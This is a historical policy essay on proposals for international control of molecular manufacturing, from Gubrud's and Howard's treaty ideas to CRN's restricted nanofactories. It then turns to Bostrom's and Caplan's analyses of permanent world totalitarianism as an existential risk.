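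The formula applies to any machines that make more machines, so it covers robots working with steel as well as nanofactories working with molecules. Ordinary factories would copy themselves far more slowly than nanofactories, which would give rivals more time to respond. If an automated economy doubled once a year, a four-hour head start would give almost no advantage, but a two-year head start would still give a ratio of 4 to 1.

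Gubrud's worst case was for assemblers and advanced AI to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive after the AI software was finished. Like Drexler, he expected each technology to speed up the other. If assemblers came early, people might have time to get used to self-copying factories before machines could also do the planning.

### Surplus people and would-be rulers

Gubrud thought war between states was the greatest danger, but he also expected upheaval within them. Countries would make what they needed from local materials, so trade would shrink and wage labour would disappear. Cities would be full of people with no work and no obvious way to improve their position. In undemocratic states, or wherever a few industrialists held most of the wealth, he feared mass deportations, genocide or "ironhanded paternalism" towards "surplus" populations. He also feared rule by "cliques of unbalanced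 egomaniacs vying for absolute power".

Drexler had reached a similar conclusion by asking what a state would do with people it no longer needed. Gubrud added that the economic upheaval might lead frightened voters to choose a demagogue, who might then be more willing to threaten other countries. He did not explain how a clique would take control, or why soldiers and officials would obey it, so this is more a warning than an argument. His account of automated armies gives part of the answer, since a clique that commanded machines would need fewer people to obey it.

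Less trade would also remove one reason for countries to keep the peace. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, later published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, notes that every significant country relies on others for trade or security, and that molecular manufacturing could change this. Trade has not reliably prevented war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. But countries that no longer need one another's goods would lose less by fighting.

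### A single security system

Gubrud thought a ban on using assemblers to make weapons had some hope of working if governments really wanted one. He worried most that countries might produce weapons in huge quantities, and he thought they could verify a promise not to do so by letting one another monitor their territory. The limits on energy make this more plausible, because a programme that used the output of forty large power stations would be much harder to hide from inspectors than a nanofactory in a cupboard.

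Inspectors would have to watch constantly, because machines that copied themselves every fifteen minutes could grow from one kilogram to 350 tonnes in less than five hours. Gubrud also expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis, when governments would want it most. He urged countries to set up controls while they were at peace and not in an arms race. For the near future, he proposed a worldwide ban on weapons in orbit and on ground weapons aimed at satellites. He also wanted early agreement on who owns the resources of the oceans and space, and further nuclear disarmament, even though he had argued that nuclear weapons might help to deter a nanotechnological attack.

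He thought countries with nanotechnology could avoid war with each other in the long run only by giving up separate national defence. They would instead develop "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". He knew that a world government might become a global tyranny, so he wanted common laws to grow by agreement, with each country keeping its own laws and customs at home.

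That still leaves the question of who would command the system's forces. The members would need enough combined power to defeat any one of them that secretly built an arsenal, which means more power than any single country has. A shared command might keep one government from misusing that power, but might be too slow to stop a build-up that took only days. A single commander could act faster, but would be in a very good position to rule the world. Gubrud gave strong reasons for countries to stop facing one another with separate armies, but did not work out how they could safely share command of a joint force.

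## 2000–2008: proposals for international control of molecular manufacturing

In January 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme with initial funding of 497 million dollars. Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that some of this research was too dangerous to continue. He thought small groups with the right knowledge might cause mass destruction without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons had needed. He rejected Drexler's active shield because it might attack the living world, much as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He saw "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic choice.

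Joy did not draft any rules, but several other people did over the next eight years. Their proposals differ mainly on who would hold the technology, what the rules would forbid, how compliance would be checked, what would happen to violators, and what ordinary people could make.

### A treaty for "inner space"

Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, argued in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002) that governments first had to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it, because no treaty could do both. He sketched a treaty for each choice.

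He adapted the milder one almost line by line from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Countries could use nanotechnology for peaceful purposes but could not develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons. Each government would authorise and supervise its own companies and laboratories, so it would largely decide what its citizens could make. Inspectors from other member countries could visit any facility after giving "reasonable advance notice". A country would be liable for damage its products did abroad, but Howard's sketch includes no penalty for secretly making weapons.

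Advance notice of inspections does little harm on the Moon, where nobody could remove a military base before the inspectors arrived, but a desktop nanofactory could be moved in time. Even if inspectors found it, they would have to work out whether it had recently been used to make water filters or drones. Howard himself asked how they would tell defensive work from offensive work, and how companies could protect their commercial secrets. Diplomats were already struggling with the same problems. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect American companies' secrets.

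Howard's stricter treaty would ban the whole field. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would monitor the ban and carry out challenge inspections of suspect sites. If a country failed to enforce the ban, the organisation could refer it to the United Nations Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had tried to remove would still apply.

Like the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for uranium, a total ban would make violations easier to recognise. But inspectors would have to know what counts as nanotechnology. Howard's dictionary definition covers work on anything smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and by 2004 ordinary computer chips had parts that small. He was willing to accept sweeping restrictions, and noted that his reasoning would also lead to the end of nuclear power and nuclear research. Governments were by then spending well over a billion dollars a year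 on nanotechnology and did not want to stop.

He also saw that governments that acted early would not know what to forbid, but those that waited until the dangers were clear might find the technology too widespread to control. He did not expect negotiations soon and asked only that diplomats begin discussing the subject. "New types of weapons of mass destruction" had been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva since 1978, but the conference was deadlocked.

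### Limits on particular weapons

Jürgen Altmann, the German physicist who had warned about micro-robots, avoided the problem of defining nanotechnology. He worked on preventive arms control, in which countries agree to limit a military technology before anyone deploys it. In studies finished in 2005 and 2006, he assessed whether each likely military use of nanotechnology would undermine existing treaties, make war more likely, or harm people and society.

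He left many uses alone, such as faster computers and lighter materials. He recommended banning very small missiles, guns that contain no metal and, with a few exceptions, mobile robots below a certain size. He also wanted a ten-year pause on body implants that had no medical purpose. The limits would apply however a country made these products, and civilian industry could carry on much as before. Rules about size are easier to check than rules about research because an inspector can measure a robot without learning how it works, although a robot small enough to break the rule is easy to hide.

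Altmann treated the feasibility of molecular manufacturing as an open question and concentrated on what armies might have within ten or twenty years. That was a sensible priority, but a nanofactory would undermine the usual kind of arms control, which limits the number of weapons. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 tanks each. Such a limit is useful because neither side can build thousands of tanks between inspections. A country that could make a million tonnes of weapons a month, as in the earlier estimate, could obey the treaty until it decided to attack, then double its force within a month by building another 20,000 fifty-tonne tanks.

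Limits on numbers would therefore have to cover the nanofactories, or perhaps the power supply, as well as the weapons. Altmann thought that controlling technologies this powerful might eventually require something closer to policing within a country. Gubrud had reached much the same conclusion in 1997, and had also left open who would command the police.

### The risks of control

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 as an all-volunteer group. In April 2003, they announced a list of 11 risks in *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers*, and Phoenix described their findings as preliminary.

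Familiar risks included an unstable arms race, competing development programmes, crime and terrorism, and gray goo. Cheap products might also ruin existing industries, disrupt society and damage the environment through overuse. The other four risks came from attempts to restrict the technology. Governments might impose abusive controls, companies might keep prices artificially high, people who were shut out might turn to a black market, and countries might try to give up the technology altogether, leaving it to others.

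Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, a background page for journalists, describes a vicious circle that a black market could set off. Citizens would buy forbidden products because the legal ones were too limited, criminals would buy from the same suppliers, and the government would respond with more repression. That would give still more people a reason to buy illegally.

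Phoenix and Treder therefore opposed both a ban and unrestricted development. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) quotes their conclusion that an "early, closely guarded, international development program" would probably keep the most control in the long run. They wanted it early because development was getting cheaper. In the Federation of American Scientists article, Phoenix estimated that a successful project might cost billions of dollars in 2003 but only $100 million ten years later. By then, many countries and companies could afford one, and a country that already had its own programme would have less reason to join an international one.

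In *Revolution in a Box*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2006) interviewed the two founders by email. They favoured developing the technology as fast as people could do so responsibly, because they thought the realistic alternative was for somebody to develop it irresponsibly. They said that strict precaution forbids any action that might be risky, and so ignores the risks of doing nothing. They preferred active precaution, which means looking for the least risky plan that could really work.

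They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational company. They thought even a medium-sized country could become the world's only superpower if it alone had molecular manufacturing and was ruthless enough. Treder also feared repeated military coups and civil wars if rival groups within a country got hold of the technology, as he wrote in an article published by IEET.

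### A nanofactory that makes only approved products

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed letting people have nanofactories at home while restricting what they could make. Drexler's limited assemblers had a similar purpose, but the nanofactories could take new designs after they were built.

A typical nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven and permanently connected to a central library of approved designs. When its owner asked for a bicycle, it would request permission from the library and would not build the bicycle unless the design carried a genuine cryptographic signature, a code that only the library could produce. The machine would also keep reporting its condition and location. It could permanently disable itself if somebody cut the connection, and the operators could disable every machine of the same model if they discovered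 a flaw. Phoenix and Treder expected that anyone who tried and failed to take one apart would face immediate arrest.

Owners could make many products, including cars, computers and more of the same restricted nanofactories, and could also invent new ones. Amateur designers would work with ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms, each several times smaller than a bacterium, and the software would not let them use smaller pieces. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer but no machinery for assembling molecules, so even a malicious designer could not turn the blocks into an unrestricted nanofactory. Children could play with a simple version of the system. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate, and some medical tools would require a doctor's request.

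The blocks are a clever way to let people invent products without letting them make new kinds of factory. They do less to prevent people from making weapons. A small drone with a camera needs no molecular machinery, so only the approval process would stop someone from making a swarm of them. Phoenix and Treder wanted software to check each design's energy, strength and computing power, but a drone needs very little energy to spy on a neighbour, so the energy check might not catch it.

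They thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable" with techniques already used in smart cards and mobile phones. The film industry had also relied on encryption to stop people copying DVDs, but in 1999 programmers broke it and published the method online. A constant connection to the library would make a nanofactory harder to break into than a DVD. But a single break-in would be much more serious, because the owner of a cracked nanofactory could use it to make more of them.

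Copying a ten-kilogram nanofactory would take about a billion joules by Freitas's energy figure, which a house with ten kilowatts to spare could supply in 28 hours. If each copy went to another house and every owner kept making copies, one cracked machine could become a thousand in 12 days. The operators could not disable the copies remotely, because whoever cracked the original would have removed that function too.

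A government could evade the restrictions more easily than a smuggler could. It could seize the library's equipment on its territory, order its engineers to open the machines, or build an unrestricted nanofactory from scratch, and no police force would arrest its scientists. The plan might therefore control ordinary people quite well but do little to stop the states that Drexler and Gubrud had worried about most. Phoenix recognised that the plan would work only if countries did not develop the technology independently, but he did not say how to stop them.

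### A world administration

The library would also need an administrator. In October 2003, Treder's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* proposed a new international body to oversee molecular manufacturing, because he thought no existing organisation could do it.

Part of the difficulty was that the body would have to do very different jobs. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, argued that organisations follow at least three kinds of ethics, depending on what they manage. Guardians such as the police protect things from loss and may use force and deception. Merchants trade and have to be honest, while librarians give information away. An agency made up of guardians might classify every useful design, and one run by merchants might charge too much for clean water. Phoenix wanted an agency that balanced security, trade and the free sharing of information.

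Treder and Phoenix thought a world agency of this kind might take up to twenty years to set up, yet Phoenix had also written that molecular manufacturing might arrive in ten. In KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), they admitted that the agency would be extremely difficult to design and that getting governments to accept it would be even harder. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, they also listed oppressive world government among the dangers.

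The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later published several stories about how the technology might develop. One of them, *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis*, is written as an American government report from August 2019. In the story, Russia announces a military nanotechnology programme and in 2013 deploys a swarm of tiny sensors on the Chechen border. The Pentagon believes that Russia is ahead. In 2015 the CIA reports that the programme is mostly propaganda, but few people believe the report.

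Meanwhile, a study attributes 5,200 American deaths to nanoparticles in an antiviral treatment. The government responds by regulating nanofactory research as if it posed the same danger, and it stops nearly all funding for five years, but private groups continue their work. In 2017 hackers paid by Russia publish part of an American company's design, and the next year the president announces a "NanoManhattan Project". As the commission finishes its report, a private group is about to announce what seems to be the first nanofactory.

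CRN stressed that the story was not a prediction. It illustrates well how hard verification would be, because the CIA and the Pentagon cannot agree whether the rival programme is working. An international inspectorate might have settled the question, but the story does not include one.

### Voluntary rules or military secrecy

The Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, had already tried a much less ambitious approach. Its Foresight Guidelines grew out of a 1999 workshop, and the institute revised them several times up to 2006. They advise developers not to build replicators that could survive in the natural environment. A replicator might, for example, depend on a fuel that does not exist in nature. Developers should also encrypt its instructions so that a copying error makes them useless instead of producing a mutant. Developers would assess their own compliance, and those who complied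 might pay less for insurance. The guidelines suggest restricting development tools, but not finished products, to responsible groups that accept the rules.

These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they would do very little to restrain a government that wanted to conquer its neighbours. The price of insurance would not deter it, and it could design a fully contained nanofactory and use it to make weapons.

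Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared several policies for molecular manufacturing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2003, including prohibition and leaving the technology to the military. He preferred light regulation combined with open civilian research, and took biotechnology as his model. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and the American government soon made similar rules a condition of research grants.

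The Asilomar rules worked well for laboratories that wanted to be safe, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from using genetic engineering in its secret biological weapons programme. Phoenix and Treder had a different criticism of an earlier version of Reynolds's study, which they thought placed every policy on a single scale from a complete ban to no restrictions. In their view, governments could control nanofactories strictly and still leave people fairly free to design products.

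Reynolds called the military option "Painting It Black", after the armed forces' secret "black" programmes. It appeals to anyone worried about terrorists, because fewer people would have the machines. Phoenix expected armies to develop molecular manufacturing even if public pressure kept it out of consumer goods, so a ban that covered only civilians might unintentionally create a military monopoly.

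Such a monopoly would give a government the power that Drexler feared. Few outsiders would know what the machines could do, and voters would have little chance to object to weapons they didn't know about. Civilians would lose the medical and economic benefits, and no independent researchers would be working on defences. Secrecy might also fail to keep the weapons away from terrorists. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them, though other scientists have questioned part of the evidence.

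The table sets out how each plan would work.

| Plan | Who holds the technology | What it forbids | How anyone checks | What happens to violators | What ordinary people may make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard: peaceful uses | Every member country | Nanotechnological weapons | Visits with advance notice | Liability for damage abroad | Whatever their government permits |
| Howard: total ban | Nobody | All nanotechnology | Constant monitoring and challenge inspections | Referral to the Security Council | Nothing |
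| Altmann | Each country | Particular weapons, such as very small robots | Inspection | Left to later treaties | Anything except those weapons |
| Phoenix and Treder | An international body, with restricted machines for the public | Unapproved products | Constant connection to a central library | Remote shutdown and arrest | Approved products, and inventions made from safe blocks |
| Foresight Guidelines | Developers who accept the rules | Replicators that can live in nature | Mostly self-assessment | Higher insurance costs | Any finished product |
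| Military control | The armed forces | Civilian development | Military security | Ordinary criminal law | Whatever the military releases |

### Who would get other countries to agree

In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, published in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, Thomas Vandermolen (2006) considered a total ban, leaving development to the market, and international regulation. Vandermolen, a lieutenant commander in the American navy, favoured regulation and thought the United States should take the lead in pursuing it, in cooperation with other countries.

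He argued that America's existing strength would not protect it. Leading in an old technology can give a country little advantage in a new one, and he thought a state with molecular manufacturing could build an overwhelming force within weeks or months. He also worried about individuals, because some hackers write computer viruses for fun and he saw no reason why others would not try the same with real viruses. He drew on the economist Carlota Perez's theory that technological revolutions pass through a crisis before laws and institutions catch up, and he feared a catastrophe if the weapons arrived before that crisis was over. He therefore wanted governments to start work on controls immediately.

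Other governments would have had reason to suspect that American leadership was an attempt to lock in an American lead, as Moscow had suspected of the Baruch Plan. The United States was spending more on nanotechnology than any other country, and $180 million of that went to its Department of Defense in 2002. To dispel the suspicion, the United States would have had to open its own military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and it had refused a much weaker form of inspection for biological weapons five years earlier. Even if it had agreed, it could not have been sure that every other country had declared all its laboratories.

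No government adopted any of these plans. The Foresight Guidelines are the only ones that developers can follow today, but they are voluntary, and nobody has built the machines they are meant for. The closest thing to official interest was a study that the United States Congress requested in December 2003 on whether nanotechnology needed guidelines on matters such as self-replicating machines and encryption. The study did not lead to binding rules on nanofactories. Governments did regulate nanoparticles, as they do in CRN's story. In 2009, for example, the European Union passed a law requiring cosmetics companies to label nanoparticle ingredients.

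Public interest in policy for molecular manufacturing stayed low. When GiveWell's staff looked into the subject in 2015, they found only a few small non-profits working on it, and they were unsure how much policy research could achieve while experts still disagreed about whether the technology was possible.

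## 2002–2008: permanent world totalitarianism as a risk in its own right

Treder and Phoenix counted oppressive world government among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, but their list did not show how bad it would be compared with the others. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) had already put a lasting world tyranny in the same category as human extinction. The paper grew out of a talk to the Foresight Institute. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the institute's website, Bostrom wondered whether the paper could become a Foresight white paper.

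### Why permanence matters more than cruelty

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover. Car theft is a personal risk and a recession in one country is a local one, and both are endurable. A fatal car crash is also personal and a genocide is also local, but both are "terminal". He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

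By this test, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not be an existential disaster. Bostrom thought it would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover. A much gentler government could be worse if it lasted forever. Suppose one world regime kills a hundred million people in ten years and then falls, while another kills nobody but permanently forbids dissent, research and space travel. The victims of the first regime suffer far more than anyone under the second. But the survivors, and the many generations that may follow them, can rebuild and try something else, which the second regime prevents every later generation from doing.

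Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans, his word for beings with much greater abilities than ours. In a "shriek", posthumans appear but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the things we value gradually disappear.

A repressive world government could cause either a crunch or a shriek. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts, and stop technological progress, which would be a crunch. An intolerant government might instead let technology advance but forbid most of the good things people could do with it, which would be a shriek. Bostrom thought a small group could set up such a government by controlling the first superintelligence, a machine far more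 intelligent than any human, and choosing its goals. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a "substantial probability". He thought the most likely bang was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology.

This classification depends on what you think is desirable, as Bostrom admitted in the case of shrieks. His example of a crunch was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. Someone who doesn't want posthumanity might think they had lost very little. But the case against permanent rule doesn't depend on wanting posthumanity, because a government that nobody can remove or persuade will keep its mistakes, including any about what is desirable.

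### A single decision-maker

Bostrom also introduced the "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2006) explained in *What is a Singleton?* that it could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons. A superintelligent machine could also be one, perhaps enforcing a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Even a moral code might qualify if everybody adopted it and it required followers to favour one another.

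He thought a good singleton could prevent arms races, including the nanotechnological one Gubrud had described, and could stop a single state or small elite from using a decisive technological lead to seize enormous resources. In this view, a world authority set up in advance might protect people from conquest.

The drawback of a singleton was that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country ruins its economy today, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign ideas and inventions gradually get in. Reformers can also point to more successful neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it.

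Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human groups had grown from bands into nation states and then international alliances. That trend is weak evidence, since political units also split. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 192 in 2006, largely because empires had broken up.

### How the worst regimes ended

A tyranny can be an existential risk only if it can last. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes a chapter on whether one could, by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Most of the other chapters cover dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

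According to the estimates Caplan used, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thought they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of the state. But the main regimes did not last long, and he asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident. He thought that if it was inherent, totalitarianism probably did not count as a global catastrophic risk.

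Caplan concluded that it was mostly an accident. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years, but he saw no serious opposition to Hitler at home and thought that Hitler would probably have stayed in power for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. This somewhat overstates Hitler's security, since German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. But Germany was losing the war by then, so the plot does not show that he would have been in danger in peacetime.

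Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, though millions of people starved under each. Their successors loosened control. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. By 1985 the Soviet leaders were struggling to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, so they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thought they could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hardliners for the job.

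He argued that these systems were most secure when conditions were worst, and that they ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. China fits this argument less well than he suggested. The Great Leap Forward, which he blamed for 30 million deaths, caused a famine that weakened Mao but did not bring him down. Other party leaders took over much of economic policy and undid some of the damage while Mao was still alive, and Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to recover his authority.

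There are also very few cases to learn from. Caplan noted that the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so connected that they count as roughly one observation.

### Why free neighbours matter

Caplan thinks new leaders softened these regimes mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. The regimes limited contact with foreigners, but senior officials were the most likely to travel, so doubt spread at the top. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then miss new ideas and might fall so far behind that other countries could remove it with little risk to themselves.

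North Korea has managed this better than Caplan's account suggests. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and, after Caplan wrote, in 2011. The country is far poorer than South Korea, but nobody has overthrown its government. China has helped it, and it has had nuclear weapons since 2006. A family dynasty and a small arsenal can evidently keep an isolated regime in power for more than 75 years, although that is far from permanent.

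Neighbours that are not free themselves can end a tyranny too. In 1979 the army of communist Vietnam overthrew Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime in proportion to its population.

Caplan thought a totalitarian government of the whole world would escape the problem entirely, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He added that a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on only dangerous changes. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, might also last, because each would only have to keep up with other stagnant countries. If one fell far enough behind for another to conquer it, the world would be closer to a single state.

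A world state would also have no foreign enemy to blame for its failures. Caplan mentioned Orwell's idea that hostile states help to prop one another up, but did not apply it to a world state. A reader named Herb Kahler did so when Econlib (2005), the blog where Caplan wrote, carried a summary of his chapter. Kahler argued that a planned world federation would be safer than Caplan feared because a would-be despot could not use an outside threat to justify emergency powers. The lack of an outside threat would be some protection, but rulers can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did when he accused engineers and party members of sabotage.

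### Technologies that would solve the succession problem

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian states last much longer. They had been very stable without it as long as their leaders stayed committed to totalitarianism. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to these regimes came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts, and cameras are not much use against them.

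Caplan worried more about brain scans that could detect those doubts, and about genetic tests that could keep independent-minded people out of the party. A more ambitious government might use genetic engineering to breed loyal citizens, or drugs to make people docile without making them much less productive. It might also extend its leader's life so that it rarely had to find a successor. He thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

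The tests would not have to be perfect. Suppose one candidate in ten is a secret sceptic, one sceptical leader is enough to end the regime, and each leader rules for 25 years. Leadership would then change 40 times in a thousand years.

| Sceptics the test catches | Chance that a sceptic takes over within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 36% |
| 99 in 100 | 4% |

The real numbers are unknown, and outsiders or accidents might end the regime anyway. Still, even a test that occasionally fails could make reform unlikely when it would otherwise be almost certain.

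Life extension looks less dependable. An ageless dictator could still die in an accident or lose his mind. Ambitious colleagues would also have more reason to overthrow him if they knew he would never die of old age. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 without waiting for him to die.

Drexler's proposed medical machines could serve several of these purposes. A device that repairs damaged cells might keep a dictator healthy, and Drexler had warned that similar devices could tranquillise whole populations. Caplan pointed out that a docile population would let a totalitarian government get its way with much less violence. Its rule might kill very few people and still be an existential disaster in Bostrom's terms.

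### Caplan's fear of world government

Caplan expected any world government to begin peacefully and democratically. The European Union had gone "perhaps half-way to regional government" without conquest, and he thought other regions might follow and the unions might eventually merge. Fear of catastrophe could speed this up. For example, a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of each country's economic policy. In August 2008, Econlib (2008) carried his warning that people who turned to world government to prevent catastrophes "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

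Caplan answered two of Bostrom's points in a footnote. In correspondence, Bostrom had suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that there was at least a modest chance that the democratic government would become totalitarian, in which case no free country would remain outside it. In his 2006 paper, Bostrom had also suggested that one nation might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications made it "highly implausible" that any nation could keep a monopoly on it long enough to do so.

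This second reply is weak because a stolen design takes time to use. Soviet spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb before Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build one. Someone who already had a nanofactory could use a stolen nanofactory design sooner, but everyone else would first have to build one. If a leader needed only a few months to make its weapons, leaks might come too late.

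Caplan advised leaving the new technologies in private hands and watching very closely what governments did with them. He argued that parents who could choose their children's genes would want many different things, but a government might want obedience. He also wanted countries to trade freely without uniting politically, and historians to explain how centralised power had led to totalitarianism.

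### The numbers

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also estimated this probability under several conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
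| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admitted that the estimates involved guesswork, and he did not derive them from a model or historical frequency. He gave numbers because he thought they made disagreements clearer and forced people to change their beliefs consistently when they learned something new.

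Caplan's numbers do not fit well with the rest of the chapter, where he wrote that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, and a single world state has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, the overall probability should be above 12.5 per cent. An overall figure of 5 per cent would mean that the chance of a single world state was at most about 20 per cent. Caplan could perhaps reply that countries might remain formally independent under a world government.

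The difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent is also weaker evidence against world government than it looks. A global totalitarian government can hardly exist alongside some two hundred independent countries, so the low figure is nearly true by definition and is little help in judging how risky a peaceful union would be.

His question also leaves out milder dictatorships. Caplan noted that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable, partly because they can provide reasonable prosperity and let their people see the outside world. A world dictatorship of that kind might be more likely to last than a totalitarian one.

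The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later treated the subject as a problem in its own right, and its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites Caplan's chapter.

### How nanofactories could lead to a world ruler

In the chapter before Caplan's in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Phoenix and Treder described the same danger, starting from molecular manufacturing. They thought technology limits how far any government can reach, and that nanofactories would extend that reach and give governments a reason to use it. An unrestricted nanofactory could let an unskilled user make any weapon within its capabilities. Most governments would therefore want to keep such machines from their own citizens and from hostile foreigners. They would also want to disarm rival governments, which would require some power above nations.

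A world government might grow slowly out of international institutions or an arms-control agency. It might also follow a war, or a surprise attack by whichever country got nanofactories first. Phoenix and Treder doubted Gubrud's view that no country would get far enough ahead, and thought a lead of even a few months could be decisive. They argued that if everyone expected the leader to attack, a country that had just built a nanofactory and had not been attacked would know it was first, and would have a strong reason to strike immediately.

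That inference could easily be wrong. Another country might have had nanofactories for a year and still be testing its weapons, or might have no wish to conquer anyone. The attacker would discover the mistake only when the other country hit back.

Phoenix and Treder thought a world government could fail in two opposite ways. It might be too strict, for example by limiting access to space so tightly that nobody could settle beyond its control. Or its restrictions might provoke a backlash, which would be worse because people had so little experience with hostile uses of the technology. They considered war and dictatorship the greatest threats, and warned that "attempts to prevent one may lead to the other".

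### The safety dilemma

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. With nanofactories, a few people could kill a very large number of others. Phoenix and Treder thought a briefcase of weapons might kill much of an unprotected stadium crowd.
2. The threat of punishment will not deter all of them.
3. So somebody has to find and stop nearly every attempt, anywhere in the world.
4. An agency that can find nearly every hidden nanofactory can also find nearly every hidden opponent.
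5. Given enough time, someone who wants to use it that way will probably gain control of it.
6. If the agency covers the whole world, its victims will have nowhere to go and no outside help.
7. So a system that protects people from mass murder may also make permanent tyranny possible.

Both sides of this dilemma appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He imagined a laboratory that had built the first assembler when designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet and other laboratories were close behind. He thought responsible countries should restrict assemblers and monitor their use until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, they should use force, because a country that went ahead without proper regulation would be committing aggression. They should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the country's people. But the countries that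 judged the danger would also gain from disarming a rival, and he proposed no independent judge. He also recommended developing surveillance technology to help enforce regulations, even though surveillance could help make the repressive world government he described permanent.

A version of the same problem reached arms-control readers in January 2007, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *The stealth threat* (Siegel, 2007), an interview with Drexler about a miniature arms race and how science and industry could prevent abuses of the new manufacturing. The Bulletin noted in its introduction that new technology might help prevent wars and fight terrorism, but that some of it might become "the tiny engines that rule". A sensor small enough to find a hidden weapons workshop could also be hidden in a politician's home.

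How much control is needed depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. Phoenix and Treder thought that if defence turned out to be fairly easy, many independent powers could coexist even if some were unreliable, but that if attack was much easier, governments would be strongly tempted to keep power very unequal. Nobody knew which was easier, because nobody had designed the weapons or the defences in detail.

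### Openness, divided power and time limits

Phoenix and Treder proposed an open research organisation that would develop defences and give them to everyone. If it succeeded, governments would have less reason to search every home. Its openness might persuade rivals that it was not secretly making weapons, but attackers could study its designs for weaknesses. Citizens could also demand to know whom an inspection agency was watching, but this would help only if they could dismiss the agency's director.

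Caplan preferred to divide power among independent countries, so that people always had somewhere to flee to and other governments to compare with their own. This is the best protection against a permanent world tyranny, but it does the least to stop misuse, because every independent country is another place where someone might build the weapons. Bostrom proposed pre-emptive force against such countries.

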